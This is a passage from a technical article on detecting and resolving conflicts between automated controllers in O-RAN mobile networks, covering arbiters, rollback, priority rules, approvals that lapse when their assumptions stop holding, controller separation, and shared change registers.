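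The results for the arbiter are more useful. It rejected 548 proposals, 98% of them because the quotas would together have exceeded the cap. That rule is an invariant on a shared quantity, much like the running total for cell B. The protected slice did not benefit, and its delays were slightly worse than with fixed settings, although the simulated radio made delays poor in every arrangement.

Published detection rates are weak evidence of how well detection would work in live networks. One system in Wadud and colleagues' survey compares new service requests with those already accepted. Its reported accuracy is 93%, but the test doesn't separate the contribution of its fixed rules from that of its language model. Another study collected 22.6 million labelled events to detect control messages that arrive out of order. In most of its tests, the detectors scored almost the same as a program that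 raises an alarm every time.

Of the 71 O-RAN papers in the survey, 41 used simulations and 19 used controllers or testbeds. The survey found no shared benchmark and no testbed experiment that detected an implicit conflict, identified the cause, fixed it and confirmed that service had recovered.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

According to Belter and Głąbowski, existing O-RAN methods mostly follow fixed rules, and may suppress an action or roll back a configuration after performance has fallen. Newer methods calculate a joint decision for all the applications. The table shows each method applied to the first minute of the example.

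| Method | Loads of A, B and C | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority for load balancing | 75%, 75%, 30% | energy saving may rarely get its way |
| Suppression, where the first order blocks others for a time | 75%, 75%, 30% or 95%, 85%, asleep | the result depends on which order arrives first |
| Rollback after degradation | 75%, 105%, asleep, until software reverses a change | B's users get poor service first |
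| Joint optimisation | 75%, 75%, 30% or 90%, 90%, asleep | needs a model of every important effect, and time to calculate |

Fixed priority is the simplest method and worked well for Sultana and colleagues, but the lower-priority xApp had no influence whenever the two disagreed. Sharma would let the more critical decision win, which is more flexible.

To roll back, the software must identify which change to reverse. In the example, waking C would bring the network back within its limits, but returning the users to A would leave A at 95%. Reversing both changes would restore the original loads, and the applications would then issue the same two orders again. Wadud and colleagues describe a method that ranks the likely causes of a fall in performance. When the evidence can't separate the causes, the method reports shared responsibility, which doesn't identify the change to reverse.

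Joint optimisation can find a solution that was in none of the proposals, such as putting C to sleep and moving only 5 points from A to B. In *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), applications specify the results they need, such as a data rate or a power limit, and an arbiter chooses the settings. The arbiter never relaxes physical limits or the operator's firm rules. Within those constraints, it meets the applications' main targets as far as possible, in the operator's order of priority.

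Xia and colleagues tested this with four applications on a simulated network of four cells, and deliberately corrupted some of the requests. The arbiter broke no limits. A simpler method that scaled the requests down to fit the physical limits left at least one protected user below the guaranteed speed in 65% to 92% of rounds. Clipping each setting into its legal range therefore isn't enough when several applications share a cell, although an operator would probably design a clipping method to take some account of the guarantees too.

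The calculation gets slower as the network grows. With six cells and 30 users, it finished within its one-second limit in only 71% of rounds. In the other rounds, the arbiter used a simpler action it had already checked. On a real cell with four phones, about 11% of calculations missed a 100-millisecond limit. An operator with thousands of cells would have to divide the problem into small areas.

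Bargaining methods also depend on applications reporting their needs honestly. In a five-cell simulation that Wadud and colleagues describe, one function that exaggerated its needs reduced overall performance by up to 10%. A supplier whose application looks better when it wins would have a reason to exaggerate, and none of the surveyed methods makes honesty the best strategy.

### Approvals that lapse

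Belter and Głąbowski approach the problem through the reasons for each approval. They describe a decision d as three things:

d = (a, α, δ)

Here, a is the action, α is the set of assumptions that must hold for it to be acceptable, and δ is the set of things it depends on, such as resources that other controllers also use. The decision is valid at time t under this condition:

Valid(d, t) = State(t) satisfies α, and Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

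The assumptions must be true now, and the dependencies must still be close to what they were. For the order to put C to sleep, the assumptions α might be that B is working, B's load is at most 60%, and C's load is at most 30%. These limits keep B's load at or below 90% after it takes over C's. The main dependency is B's spare capacity.

At minute 0, B is at 55% and the order is valid. If the load-balancing order takes effect first, B rises to 75% and the approval lapses, even though nobody has touched C. Liu and colleagues' version check could miss this, because the settings of B and C may be unchanged. The outdated plan at AWS caused damage because nothing withdrew its approval in this way.

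If software checks both orders in the same second, B is at 55% in both checks and no assumption has failed yet. Belter and Głąbowski therefore also look for dependencies that two decisions share. Many applications use the same cell without harm, so a shared dependency is only a reason to check further. That further check would have to add up the orders' effects on B, as the running total does.

Once the software finds a conflict, it can accept, modify, delay, reject or roll back an action. It uses three criteria to decide which controller has priority, and two more to help choose the response.

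| Criterion | Load balancing | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Service criticality | relieves a cell that is already too full | saves electricity |
| Operator's policy | first at busy times, for example | first at night, for example |
| Urgency | users have poor service now | can wait an hour |
| Reversibility | users can move back quickly | C may take minutes to wake |
| Severity if the conflict goes ahead | B's users also lose service | none for energy saving itself |

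At a busy time, all of these favour load balancing, so the software would delay the order for C to sleep, or wake C first if it were already asleep. It could also modify the order. In Belter and Głąbowski's own example, the software lowers a carrier's power instead of switching it off, which saves some energy and keeps the capacity available.

The criteria will sometimes favor different controllers. A fast controller's decision may expire in 100 milliseconds but matter little, while a slow controller protects emergency coverage. Belter and Głąbowski combine criticality, policy and urgency into one priority, but they don't say how to weight them or what to do when two controllers are equally important or have goals that can't be compared.

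Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme prevents harm, how much time it adds or how it copes with many controllers. The hardest part is finding the assumptions behind a decision by a neural network or language model, which doesn't list them. Belter and Głąbowski suggest four sources:

- the operator's own rules, which apply whatever the model was thinking
- a record of the network's state when the model made the decision
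- methods that estimate which inputs influenced the model most
- a history of the conditions in which similar decisions turned out well or badly

Suppose the energy-saving model puts C to sleep at 9 p.m. because it has learned that traffic falls after nine. The decision depends on traffic staying low for the next few hours. A record of the loads at nine doesn't include that condition, and an analysis of the inputs might show only that the time of day mattered. If a concert ends nearby at eleven, the approval lapses only when B's load rises, and by then it may be too late to wake C before people notice.

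When the list of assumptions is incomplete, Belter and Głąbowski would initially accept a decision only while the relevant conditions stay unchanged. Loads change every second, so an approval tied to a load of exactly 55% would lapse almost at once. A limit calculated from the invariant, such as 60%, is more practical, but setting it requires knowing which invariant matters. The scheme should therefore work best for conflicts that engineers already understand and worst for implicit ones.

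### Keeping controllers apart

Some engineers would avoid most of these mechanisms by giving each controller its own parameters. Xia and colleagues mention an earlier system, OrchestRAN, that never lets two models control the same parameter. This rules out direct conflicts without any monitoring. It would not help with cells A, B and C, because the two applications already control different things. One switches cells on and off, and the other moves users.

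To prevent that conflict, the operator would have to let only one application affect B's load, which in practice means merging the two applications. Wadud and colleagues describe a method that combines separately trained models into one, but the operator must retrain the combined model to add another application. Merging also makes it harder to use applications from different suppliers.

Dividing controllers by area leaves fewer pairs to check. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs, but four separate groups of five form only 40. Cells affect their neighbours, though, so controllers in adjacent areas still interact at the borders. O-RAN has no specification for settling conflicts between two RICs, according to Wadud and colleagues. An operator could hold the border cells' settings constant, but in a square of ten by ten cells, 36 are on the edge, so more than a third of the area would lose the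 benefit of automatic control.

Taking turns would stop the cycle between A, B and C without anyone needing to understand the applications, but it requires a good estimate of how long an effect takes to appear. If five applications share a cell and each turn lasts eight seconds, each can act only once every 40 seconds, which is fast enough for energy saving but much too slow for handovers.

Strict separation can also rule out harmless sharing. In another study in the survey, two controllers in simulation could safely adjust the same parameter if their acceptable ranges for it overlapped. Separation is still the sensible starting point because it is easy to inspect, and simple methods such as fixed priorities have been tested more on real equipment than learned models of conflict. The operator would then need running totals and expiring approvals only for quantities that controllers can't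 avoid sharing, such as load and coverage.

### What a change board used to notice

Before automation, engineers handled conflicting goals by retuning the network from time to time. Many operators also held regular change board meetings, where staff from different teams reviewed each other's planned changes. If one team wanted to put C to sleep and another wanted to move users to B, somebody would probably ask who else was relying on B that night, and one of the changes would wait.

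A board can also spot an implicit conflict. Suppose an energy-saving team wants to switch off cell 12 because a neighbouring cell covers the valley. An engineer on the board may know that another team plans to tilt that neighbour's antenna down next week to reduce interference. Either change alone is safe, but together they would leave the valley without coverage.

Boards miss conflicts too, and they can't meet every minute. In an early automated design covered in Wadud and colleagues' survey, a central program predicted the effects of requested settings and presented the best options, and the operator chose among them. If settings are applied automatically, the operator has to make that choice in advance by writing down whether capacity or energy takes priority at each time of day.

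The gate also needs a shared register where every application and engineer records each change and its expected effects before making it. For cell 12, the register would show that the sleep order depends on the neighbour's tilt, so the later request to change the tilt would have to wait until cell 12 was awake. Software can compare the expected effects with later measurements and restrict any application whose predictions are often wrong.

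Researchers have built parts of such a register. One system in the survey records each rApp's proposal and predicted effects, applies a published rule, and links the decision to the measured result. It handled 932 decisions from simulated conflicts in an average of 15.4 seconds each, which is acceptable for slow changes like putting a cell to sleep. Another system checks weather, local events and traffic before it accepts a change, but its developers have tried it only on past data from 800 cells. Neither system could account for the planned tilt unless the other team had entered it.
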